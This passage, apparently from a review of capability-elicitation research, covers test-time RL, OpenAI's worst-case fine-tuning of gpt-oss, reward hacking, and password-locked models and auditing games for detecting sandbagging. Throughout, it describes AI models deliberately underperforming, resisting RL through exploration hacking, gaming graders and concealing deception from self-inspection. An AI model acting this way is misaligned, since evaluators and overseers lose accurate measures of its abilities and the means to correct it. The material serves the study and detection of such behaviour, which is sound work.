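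The size of the change is less certain than its direction, because the "before" scores come from other groups' tests and the "after" scores from Wang and Heckel's own. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the base version of a Llama model rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, but the fine-tuned version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. The additional training may have harmed the fine-tuned version slightly, or the two test set-ups may have differed. Wang and Heckel also limited replies to 3,072 tokens, which could lower the scores of models that reason at length. The base model's gain is still large enough to show that it could learn the task with very little help.

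The method is also useful where labelled data would be expensive. On a benchmark of hospital cases, the model uses a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and scans to choose among four conditions. The first stage used four labelled cases, one for each condition. Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%, and MedGemma-3-4B rose from 69.4% to 86%.

Supervised fine-tuning gives less stable results, because the score depends on which examples the tester picks. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a smaller Qwen mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by over 16%. With the two-stage method, it varied by less than 1% across three random choices of the labelled question. But the comparison is uneven, because the supervised runs used different data sources, while the two-stage runs changed only one question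 and otherwise trained on the same benchmark. The result supports only the narrower claim that a tester who uses the two-stage method has one less arbitrary choice to make.

Training on the test questions could inflate a model's score, even without the answers. To check, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. Scores were only slightly lower on the unseen half, so the models had learned something that carried over to new questions from the same benchmark. A tester can avoid the problem entirely by using this split and reporting only the score on the unseen half.

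Wrong majority votes are harder to deal with. Suppose 10 of a model's 32 replies give the same wrong answer, 6 give the right answer and the rest give various other answers. The wrong answer wins the vote and gets an advantage of about 1.5, while the right answer gets about −0.7. Training then makes the model less likely to give the right answer, which it could already reach. So the method tends to strengthen what a model does most often and can hide a skill that appears in only a minority of replies. If a model deliberately gave the same wrong answer in all 32 replies, they would all earn the same reward, their advantages would be zero, and training would not remove the sandbagging.

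The vote can also reward answers unrelated to the question. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage on the hospital cases, Qwen2.5-1.5B diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies. Because its replies agreed almost perfectly, it earned the full reward, although its accuracy was 25.0%. Training the model on labelled cases beforehand prevented this. The method does not suit programming because two correct programs rarely match, which makes agreement a poor sign of correctness.

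In one comparison on school word problems, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as a direct test, while supervised fine-tuning on large public datasets took 32 times as long. The model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and a smaller supervised dataset would have narrowed the gap.

### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, so tests of the released version don't show what someone determined to misuse it could make it do. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out by training the model for misuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. The researchers assumed an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used RL to stop the larger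 gpt-oss model from refusing requests, and then to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

Their main comparison was with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" capability level in its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, training raised the scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. The released model had scored zero on one test because it refused, so that score didn't measure its knowledge. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the two models did about equally well. The fine-tuned model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

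In cybersecurity, the gain was small enough to be due to chance, and the model still scored below o3. The model had never refused these tasks, so training could not raise its score by removing refusals. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Supervised fine-tuning and two ways of sampling more attempts added at most four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group found that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either domain.

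This is much stronger evidence than a test of the released model alone, but it still gives only a lower bound on what an adversary could achieve. Wallace and colleagues list several possible shortcomings in their work, including small training sets, simple tools and no further pretraining on the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out. They did not fine-tune the rival open models, so gpt-oss probably looked more dangerous by comparison than it was. The comparison with o3 also relies on OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below the threshold.

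Outsiders could check part of that reasoning. METR (2025) reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI said it had adopted. These included training on material closer to the test of laboratory procedures and separating refusals from real failures in the results. METR's remaining concern was that OpenAI would not disclose what score would have counted as High, though OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review. It removed one reference at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change.

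The AI company Thinking Machines has since adopted the idea for its open model Inkling, released in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* credits OpenAI for the framework. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then tested both on dangerous tasks in fields including biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned models gave no help beyond what existing open models offered. The company describes training the models only to stop refusing, not to improve their skill in a particular field, so its test rules out less than OpenAI's did.

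### Exploration hacking

A model that sometimes sandbags during RL should learn to stop, because it earns more reward when it does its best. Hubinger worries about a model that never makes a successful attempt. He calls this exploration hacking, and RL fine-tuning is trustworthy only if it isn't happening. In his cloud-computing example, a model that could train other models never does. Every reward is zero and GRPO has nothing to reinforce, so the training record looks the same as that of a model without the skill.

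A model that tries to resist RL by failing on purpose must fail very consistently. A single success in a group of 64 attempts gets an advantage of 7.9, and if the model succeeded once in every 10,000 attempts, a run as large as DeepSeek's would contain hundreds of successes. Partial credit makes resistance harder, because the model must also make its failures equally bad. Even so, *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that language models can learn to resist RL in this way.

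Hubinger's first remedy is to mix in human demonstrations. Supervised training on them is meant to make the model succeed some of the time, so that RL has something to reward. But this requires people who can do the task, and the tester may have chosen RL because no one could.

He therefore suggests fine-tuning the model on the best demonstrations people can write, even if they are weak, and then using RL to push it beyond them. To hide its full ability, a model would have to follow the demonstrations on tasks that people can do and fail only on those they can't. It could not do this reliably without being able to tell the two kinds of task apart.

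This fails when the difference is obvious. Hubinger imagines training a model to examine its own internal workings for signs of deception, using demonstrations from other models whose deception researchers had already found. A deceptive model that recognised its own kind of deception could reason that nobody had caught it yet, so no demonstration of that case could exist. It could then safely report nothing. Its report would be weak evidence that it wasn't deceptive, even after extensive training to find deception in itself.

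### Reward hacking

RL can also make a score too high. Training rewards whatever the grader accepts, which is not always a solution to the task. A model is reward hacking when it learns to earn reward without doing the task, as with the repeated diagnoses of appendicitis.

A faulty verifier is more dangerous in RL than in best-of-N sampling, where it accepts a fixed share of the model's wrong answers. In RL, the model learns from the accepted answers, so that share can grow. If the verifier wrongly accepts one of 64 attempts at a problem the model can't solve, GRPO treats that attempt as a rare success and gives it an advantage of 7.9. After enough rounds of training, the model may produce that kind of wrong answer most of the time.

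Trained models used as graders are especially easy to exploit. DeepSeek graded mathematics and programming with simple rules because it had found that learned reward models are prone to reward hacking in large runs. It used reward models to judge general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training against them for longer risked reward hacking. In *PAPO*, rewarding only the quality of a solution's steps, regardless of the final answer, also led to reward hacking.

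Fixed rules have weaknesses too. *Physics-R1* (2026) compared a reward for the correct answer alone with a five-component reward. The five-component reward could favour a wrong answer for its mathematical formatting, and the researchers recommend the simpler one. A model can also earn a high reward by looking up answers. Solutions to OpenAI's security exercises were online, so Wallace and colleagues blocked the websites hosting them during training, and they saw no cases of the model cheating with the browser.

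A tester can catch much of this by scoring the final model with a different grader from the one used in training, on tasks set aside at the start. Wallace and colleagues kept the hardest security exercises for the final test and used a separate set to decide when to stop training. If the training reward keeps rising while the independent score stays flat, the model is probably exploiting the grader or has memorised its training tasks. But if both graders have the same flaw, they will accept the same wrong answers, so the tester should also read some of the highest-scoring attempts.

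## Whether training reveals a capability or adds one

A high score after fine-tuning or RL shows what the trained model can do, but not what it could do before, because enough training will teach a model almost anything. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent skill and a model without it can start from the same score and both improve with more training data. The difference matters for safety because someone with a small budget may be able to bring out a latent skill, but to teach a missing one they also need the information that makes up the skill.

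To judge whether training reveals a capability or adds one, researchers have examined how much information the training supplied, how few weights it had to change, whether the gains spread to other tasks, and whether the model ever succeeds without that training.

### How much information the training supplied

The number of training examples is a rough measure of information, since one example may be a single letter or a long laboratory protocol. Donoway and colleagues count bits instead. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 1/8, its loss on that answer is $-\log_2(1/8) = 3$ bits. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on the $i$-th training answer just before the model trains on it, and let $L$ be the finished model's average loss on new questions. The excess description length is

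$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L).$$

It estimates how much the model absorbed from the training answers that also helps on new questions.

Suppose two models train on 100 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and both finish at 0.1 bits. One drops to 0.1 after a single example, so its EDL is 0.9 bits. The other improves at a steady rate until the last example, with an average loss of 0.55 bits, so its EDL is $100 \times (0.55 - 0.1) = 45$ bits. The slower model absorbed fifty times as much information, despite having the same starting and final losses.

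A few bits of information can be enough when training only has to show the model what the tester wants. "What is 2 + 2?" has several reasonable answers, including "4" and "a simple addition problem", and a model that can already add needs one example to give the right kind. Learning a skill with many unfamiliar parts takes more examples. If the skill has 50 parts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to cover them all.

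EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows when training brings out an existing skill, but it can rise at first when training teaches a new one, because each part the model learns makes the others more useful. Learning the answer format can also cause an early drop that obscures this difference, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

They also changed what the model knew beforehand. Teaching a model multiplication first turned a later task from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern, and cut the information that task needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the measure tracks prior knowledge. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports the same contrast across several model families and tasks, from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. In some cases a single example was enough to reach much of a model's maximum performance. But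 EDL depends on the training method as well as the model, so no fixed number of bits separates the two cases. The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning so far.

### How few weights it had to change

Another way to limit what training can teach is to update only a few of the model's parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures how much of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one can be recovered by training a small number of randomly chosen parameters and freezing the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. As the number of trained parameters grew, the share recovered followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families,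 including reasoning models.

At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 characters of plain text. That is far too little for a dictionary or a chemistry course, so nearly all the knowledge behind the recovered performance must have come from pretraining. The 95% result is weaker evidence, because 10,000 parameters could hold 20,000 characters, enough for a short word list or a set of rules. "Up to half" also describes only the best case. Some of the recovered gap may come from learning the answer format.

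A model may already have had a skill even if fine-tuning had to adjust many randomly chosen parameters to elicit it. A better choice of parameters might elicit the skill with fewer, so the researchers describe their counts as upper bounds on the minimum.

### RL from one example

RL can also work with almost no data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on 1,209 problems. Training on most of the other single problems they tried also raised accuracy by about 30 points or more. The exceptions were two problems on which it was hard for the model to earn any reward.

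One of the successful problems is to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The answer in the key is 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 samples and 12.8 in 6.3%. RL therefore rewarded the less accurate answer. The model still got better at other problems, but it cannot have learned geometry or number theory from that reward.

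The model trained heavily on its one example, attempting the problem 1,024 times per step. Its accuracy on that problem was close to 100% before step 100, but its test scores kept improving for more than a thousand steps. The method also worked on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Llama model and a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. But Wang and colleagues found that fixing the format of the answers may account for most of the gain from some training problems, and for a large part of the gain from the full set. So the 37.6-point gain does not measure how much hidden mathematical skill the training revealed.

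### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards at random. GRPO with these rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. On Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, such rewards often brought no gain.

Shao and colleagues attribute the result to GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far one update can change an attempt's probability. They argue that the rule favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python-like code without running it, which is associated with better scores in this model. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%.

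The model may also have memorised the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 when shown the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the prompt template probably made the model's starting score too low, which would inflate any gain.

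*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. According to the review, the paper found the clipping effect too small to matter and reported gains on models outside the Qwen family. The paper suggests that stronger models benefit because fewer of their wrong answers receive a reward by chance.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic word problems to avoid memorised questions. They trained checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B with RL for 500 steps. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, from 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3. Shortly into mid-training, a later stage with more task-focused data, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points. Memorised test questions therefore can't explain every gain.

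In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. Picking the best run requires the answer key, but the increase is far too large to be noise in the test. The training contained no mathematics problems and no information about which answers were correct, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to solve the real problems.

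A gain from random rewards is therefore strong evidence that the ability, or a memory of the answers, was already there. But random rewards are an unreliable test. Only four of the eight runs produced the 26.8-point average, and across twelve mid-training checkpoints the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. A failure to improve is very weak evidence that the ability was missing, as the checkpoint from the end of pretraining shows. In the conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend using such rewards as a control. If a new training method improves a model no more than random rewards do, it probably taught the model little.

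### Whether gains spread to other tasks

If training on geometry improves a model's algebra, the model cannot simply have memorised the training answers. Wang and colleagues found that training on one problem could improve performance on other kinds of problem, even outside mathematics. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, training on the best single mathematics problem raised accuracy from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on the full set of 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%.

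A small change in how a model writes its answers can look like a skill that transfers beyond the subject it was trained on. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared base models with versions trained with RL on mathematics, scoring their replies to multiple-choice tests in other subjects twice. The first scoring used public extraction programs, most of which look for the answer inside a box, as mathematics benchmarks require. The second used one program that also accepts an answer stated in the text. In one example, both models answered correctly, but the base model wrote "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put B in a box. A program that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong.

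On four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, the public programs measured an average gain of 22.5 points and Lyu's program measured 4.0, so about 82% of the reported gain came from format. The figure was 77% when language models read the replies instead. On a larger pair, with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from format, because the base model already used the box when asked. In an essay on earlier RL results, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suggest that a gain in reasoning should at least exceed what few-shot prompting gets from the base model.

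Even a real gain on other tasks doesn't show whether training revealed a skill or taught it. A model trained to check its arithmetic will do better in physics and accounting too, whether or not it already knew how to check. Gains on other tasks rule out memorised training answers as the explanation, but they are the weakest of the four kinds of evidence about where a skill came from.

### Whether the untrained model ever succeeds

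The most direct evidence that a model already had a capability is a success before training. Suppose a model solves each problem on a benchmark in 5% of attempts. After RL, it solves 70% of the problems, each in 80% of attempts, and never solves the others. The table shows pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, averaged over the problems.

| Attempts | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
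| 1 | 5.0% | 56.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 70.0% |
| 24 | 70.8% | 70.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 70.0% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who makes only one attempt at each problem. But it solves no problem that the original model could not, and it can no longer solve 30% of the problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same crossing in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared Qwen and Llama models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems than the untrained ones at small $k$ but fewer at large $k$. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems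 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

On AIME 2024, the base model solved almost every problem that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. The results suggested that the base model would often write such solutions itself, though this check used only two problems. Training on a stronger model's solutions had a different effect. A Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output scored higher than its base model at every $k$, which suggests that it learned something new. In the test-time RL experiments described earlier, a model trained this way also had a lasting lead.

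#### Objections

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes after many attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to grade-school problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one soundly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the programming results support the findings, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

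Longer training might also change the result. When Yue and colleagues increased the training attempts per question from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They leave open whether much more RL would reverse this. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled RL let models solve new problems.

It is also questionable whether a very rare success counts as a capability. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right half the time will finish about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the success rate per step to 95%, it will finish 36% of the time. RL has only made existing skills more reliable, but in practice the model can now do a task it could not do before.

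#### RL with help from a teacher

In June 2026, Cai and colleagues published a curriculum method that mixes a few teacher solutions into RL. It raised both pass@1 and pass@256 on average. Before this training, five models failed a total of 538 problems in all 256 attempts, counting each model's failures separately. After it, they solved 226 of these but failed 38 others that they had solved before.

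Some of the 226 may have been solvable before training. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row show only that the success rate is below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved 12.2% of AIME 2025 in 256 attempts, less than half of what it scored with an unoptimised prompt in either of the GEPA studies described earlier. Part of that model's gain may come from fixing whatever held its starting scores down.

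In the same experiments, ordinary RL slightly lowered pass@256 on average, but raised it by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by about 15 for a Llama model. So the finding that RL shrinks the set of solvable problems does not hold for every model.

The curriculum results also show that different kinds of evidence can conflict. Each round used only 20 to 43 teacher solutions, which seems too few to teach much mathematics. Yet after training, the model could solve problems it had previously failed 256 times. The teacher's solutions were long, structured arguments, so each could convey a new method as well as a hint about which known method to use. If a model succeeds before training, with sound reasoning, it already had the capability, but if it fails repeatedly and succeeds only after training, the training may have either revealed the capability or added it.

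### When the distinction matters

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to elicit a dangerous capability. A developer can prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse requests, or fine-tune the model for the particular task. The question of whether elicitation reveals a capability or teaches it arises mainly with fine-tuning, or with a prompt that supplies knowledge.

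Whether training reveals a capability or adds one matters most for a model that users can reach only through a company's interface. If training on one example or adjusting a hundred parameters brings out a skill, a user might find a prompt that does the same. If the skill took 100,000 expert demonstrations, a prompt is much less likely to bring it out. A tester who treats both results alike will either miss a real risk or report one that users can't easily create.

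Knowing whether training revealed a skill or added it also helps a developer decide what to protect. If the training data supplied the skill, anyone with that data could probably teach it to another model, so withholding this model would achieve less. The distinction also matters when a developer suspects sandbagging, because if training added the skill, the model wasn't hiding it before.

For a model with published weights, whether training reveals a skill or adds it matters less than how much the skill costs to obtain. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss measured what an attacker could achieve with a realistic budget, and a newly taught skill would have been just as dangerous as a latent one. The distinction also matters little when a tester gives several models the same training to compare their potential.

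If the score stays low after training, the tester doesn't need to settle whether training reveals a capability or adds one. If a model still fails after training that could have taught it the skill, it is less likely to have had the skill beforehand, provided that the training worked and the model did not resist it.

When a fine-tuned model scores high, a tester can report its scores after different amounts of training, the number of training examples and trained parameters, and the model's pass@k before fine-tuning. Readers can then judge whether the training revealed the skill or added it.

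## Comparing techniques on models with known hidden capabilities

Researchers can remove much of this uncertainty by hiding a capability themselves. They train a model to do a task well under one special condition and badly otherwise, so they know that the skill is there and how well the model scores when it uses it. They then try each elicitation technique without the special condition and measure how much of the skill comes back. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, define recovery as

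$$R = \frac{s_{\text{elicited}} - s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{locked}}},$$

where $s_{\text{locked}}$ is the score under ordinary testing, $s_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the score under the special condition and $s_{\text{elicited}}$ is the score after elicitation. If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% under the special condition and 50% after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning has recovered 75% of the hidden performance. With an ordinary model, the tester never learns $s_{\text{ceiling}}$.

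### Password-locked models

In the best-known experiments of this kind, Greenblatt and colleagues used a password as the special condition. The model gave strong answers when the prompt contained the password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the strong answers without the password, as an outside auditor would have to.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weaker model it imitates |
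|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Pythia-1B |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | 3,726 | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B |

They set aside 30% of the problems in each task for elicitation and measured accuracy on another 20%. A fifth task, described below, used tiny models trained from scratch.

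#### Good demonstrations

On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. A worked solution gives the model hundreds of tokens to learn from, whereas an MMLU answer is one of four letters, which carries at most two bits of information and is easy to memorise. The locked model answered badly even though the MMLU prompt already contained one correctly solved example, so few-shot prompting alone did not remove the lock.

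Explaining faulty programs was the exception among the long tasks. Accuracy rose after very few demonstrations but levelled off well below the ceiling. The locked model's strong answers came from RL, and the reference explanations used as demonstrations were probably hard for it to imitate. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead used samples of the strong answers, which a real tester would not have, accuracy came very close to the ceiling.

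#### Demonstrations from a weaker model

The researchers also fine-tuned the locked models on demonstrations written by Llama-7B, an older model that often made mistakes. They outperformed Llama-7B but often remained far below their own ceilings, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of some real safety tests. Anthropic, for example, had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

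#### Demonstrations from one subject

Fine-tuning on one part of a task usually unlocked the rest. Training on 512 demonstrations from a single subject area or difficulty level of MATH raised accuracy on the other parts as much as training on a mixture did. On MMLU, the result depended on the subject. The effect also carried over between code and mathematics when one model was locked on both. This held when each domain had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

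The model also underperformed on a subject that the researchers had left out of the locking, and demonstrations from that subject were no more effective than usual. So a tester can't count on a subject that the lock did not explicitly cover to make the hidden capabilities easier to recover.

#### Scores without demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues tried two simple forms of RL for cases where nobody can write good answers but a program can check them. In each of 50 rounds of expert iteration, the model attempted 640 problems and then trained on its 64 best answers. In each of 12 rounds of iterated DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), the model wrote two answers to each of 1,100 problems, and training made the better answer of each pair more likely than the worse one.

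Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining faulty programs, as long as the locked model sometimes succeeded. They did much worse on MATH, where a model imitating Pythia-1B almost never succeeded.

As with GRPO, these methods give the model little to learn from when successes are rare. At a 10% success rate, 640 attempts give about 64 right answers, enough to fill the training batch. At 1%, they give about six, and the other 58 answers in the batch are wrong. For DPO, a 1% success rate means that only about 22 of the 1,100 pairs contain one right and one wrong answer.

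A few mediocre demonstrations can give RL its first successes to reinforce. When the researchers fine-tuned locked models on a small number of answers from Pythia-7B and then applied RL, the models often reached high accuracy in fewer attempts than with RL alone. This supports Hubinger's suggestion of combining weak demonstrations with RL. Jang and colleagues later found that RL recovered little or nothing from some locked models with 14 billion parameters, while supervised fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored their skills.

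### The auditing game

In these experiments the researchers knew that there was a hidden capability to recover, but an auditor usually doesn't know this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether elicitation can also reveal which models are hiding a capability. Two teams from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic played against each other. The red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on at least one task unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless. The blue team had to work out which models were hiding a capability.

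The tasks were general reasoning, programming, GPQA-Diamond, tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, and Intercode CTF, a set of security exercises in which an agent uses tools to find a hidden text. The blue team could compare the models with Llama-3.1-8B, which it knew was harmless. The team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then 80 more when it could train them. To win, it had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to both hiding models and at most 50% to each harmless one.

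| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid ability on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid ability on Intercode CTF | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model of five correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it named Cedar as the only model it would deploy. The probabilities may be more extreme than the team's actual beliefs, because the rules rewarded confidence. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, a blue team identified one of the two models with hidden capabilities and raised no false alarms.

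#### Why prompting misled the auditors

The blue team based most of its first-phase verdicts on prompting. It tried few-shot prompts and sixteen system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses. Cedar improved less than Yew and the reference model did, although the team had expected models hiding capabilities to improve more than harmless ones. Irrelevant prompts also sometimes raised the scores of harmless models by as much as the hiding models gained. Different harmless models responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a poor guide to how much improvement was normal.

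Prompting helped in one case, when one prompt raised Oak's score on Intercode CTF by eight percentage points. The team correctly flagged Oak, but it also raised many false alarms.

Yew was a copy of the reference model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The blue team expected a model of that size to do better, so it took Yew's ordinary mistakes as evidence of sandbagging.

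#### What a single demonstration recovered

In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned models on one transcript of a Claude model solving a question from the test task. It trained on the transcript many times and kept the version that scored highest on the task. Cedar improved a lot and always scored higher than it did with its password. The team did not have time to train on Intercode CTF during the game. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, so the method would have exposed Oak as well.

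But harmless models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA-Diamond, which kept the blue team convinced that it was sandbagging. The reference model gained 10 points on part of the reasoning test. Some gain would appear even without hidden ability, because the team kept the best of many versions. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%. The opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model could repeat the moves in the demonstration.

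An improvement after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything, because ordinary under-elicitation or a demonstration that gives away the answer can produce the same result. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it. Training on the test task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, regardless of what the auditors believed about them.

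#### Training on other tasks

Cedar hid its ability across many tasks, and training it on one task usually improved the others. Training on a single GPQA-Diamond transcript raised its score by 17 points on Intercode CTF and by 41 on tic-tac-toe. Oak hid its ability on only one task. Training it on a reasoning question raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its Intercode CTF score. During the game, this lack of improvement led the blue team to drop its correct suspicion of Oak.

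The choice of demonstrations probably explains the difference from the password-locked models. Greenblatt and colleagues trained on subjects in which the model was also underperforming, so the demonstrations contradicted its behaviour. Oak was already performing as well as it could on the reasoning questions, so training on them had no underperformance to correct.

Training models not to refuse harmful requests did not help either. Refusals fell almost to zero, but neither of the two models with hidden capabilities scored better on the tests, and most scores declined.

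### Comparisons from 2026

Later studies confirm that fine-tuning can remove password locks, but they also show that the result depends heavily on the details. In Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, fine-tuning eleven models recovered 90% to 103% of their hidden performance on school science questions. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and recovery was about as good in the largest as in the smallest.

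*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tests several techniques on the same locked versions of two small Mistral models. One lock is a plain password. The other, called circuit-broken, also disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with the fine-tuning and noise figures averaged over five runs.

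| Technique | Plain lock, base model | Plain lock, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's reply for it | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

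On the plain locks, prompting beat fine-tuning by a wide margin, the reverse of the result in the auditing game. This is partly because the fine-tuning used only four demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred on multiple-choice questions. These locks were also easy to defeat with a prompt, unlike Cedar's.

Training on so few examples also gives erratic results. Niyigaba and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to underperform and then fine-tuned it on four demonstrations. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 32 points between runs. With sixteen demonstrations, the average was 92% and the standard deviation was one point. A tester who did only one training run on four examples could easily have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge.

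Prompting was no more reliable on models that were only told to underperform. Including five solved examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 27% to 73% but lowered a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's score from 24% to 16%.

#### Noise and edits to internal activity

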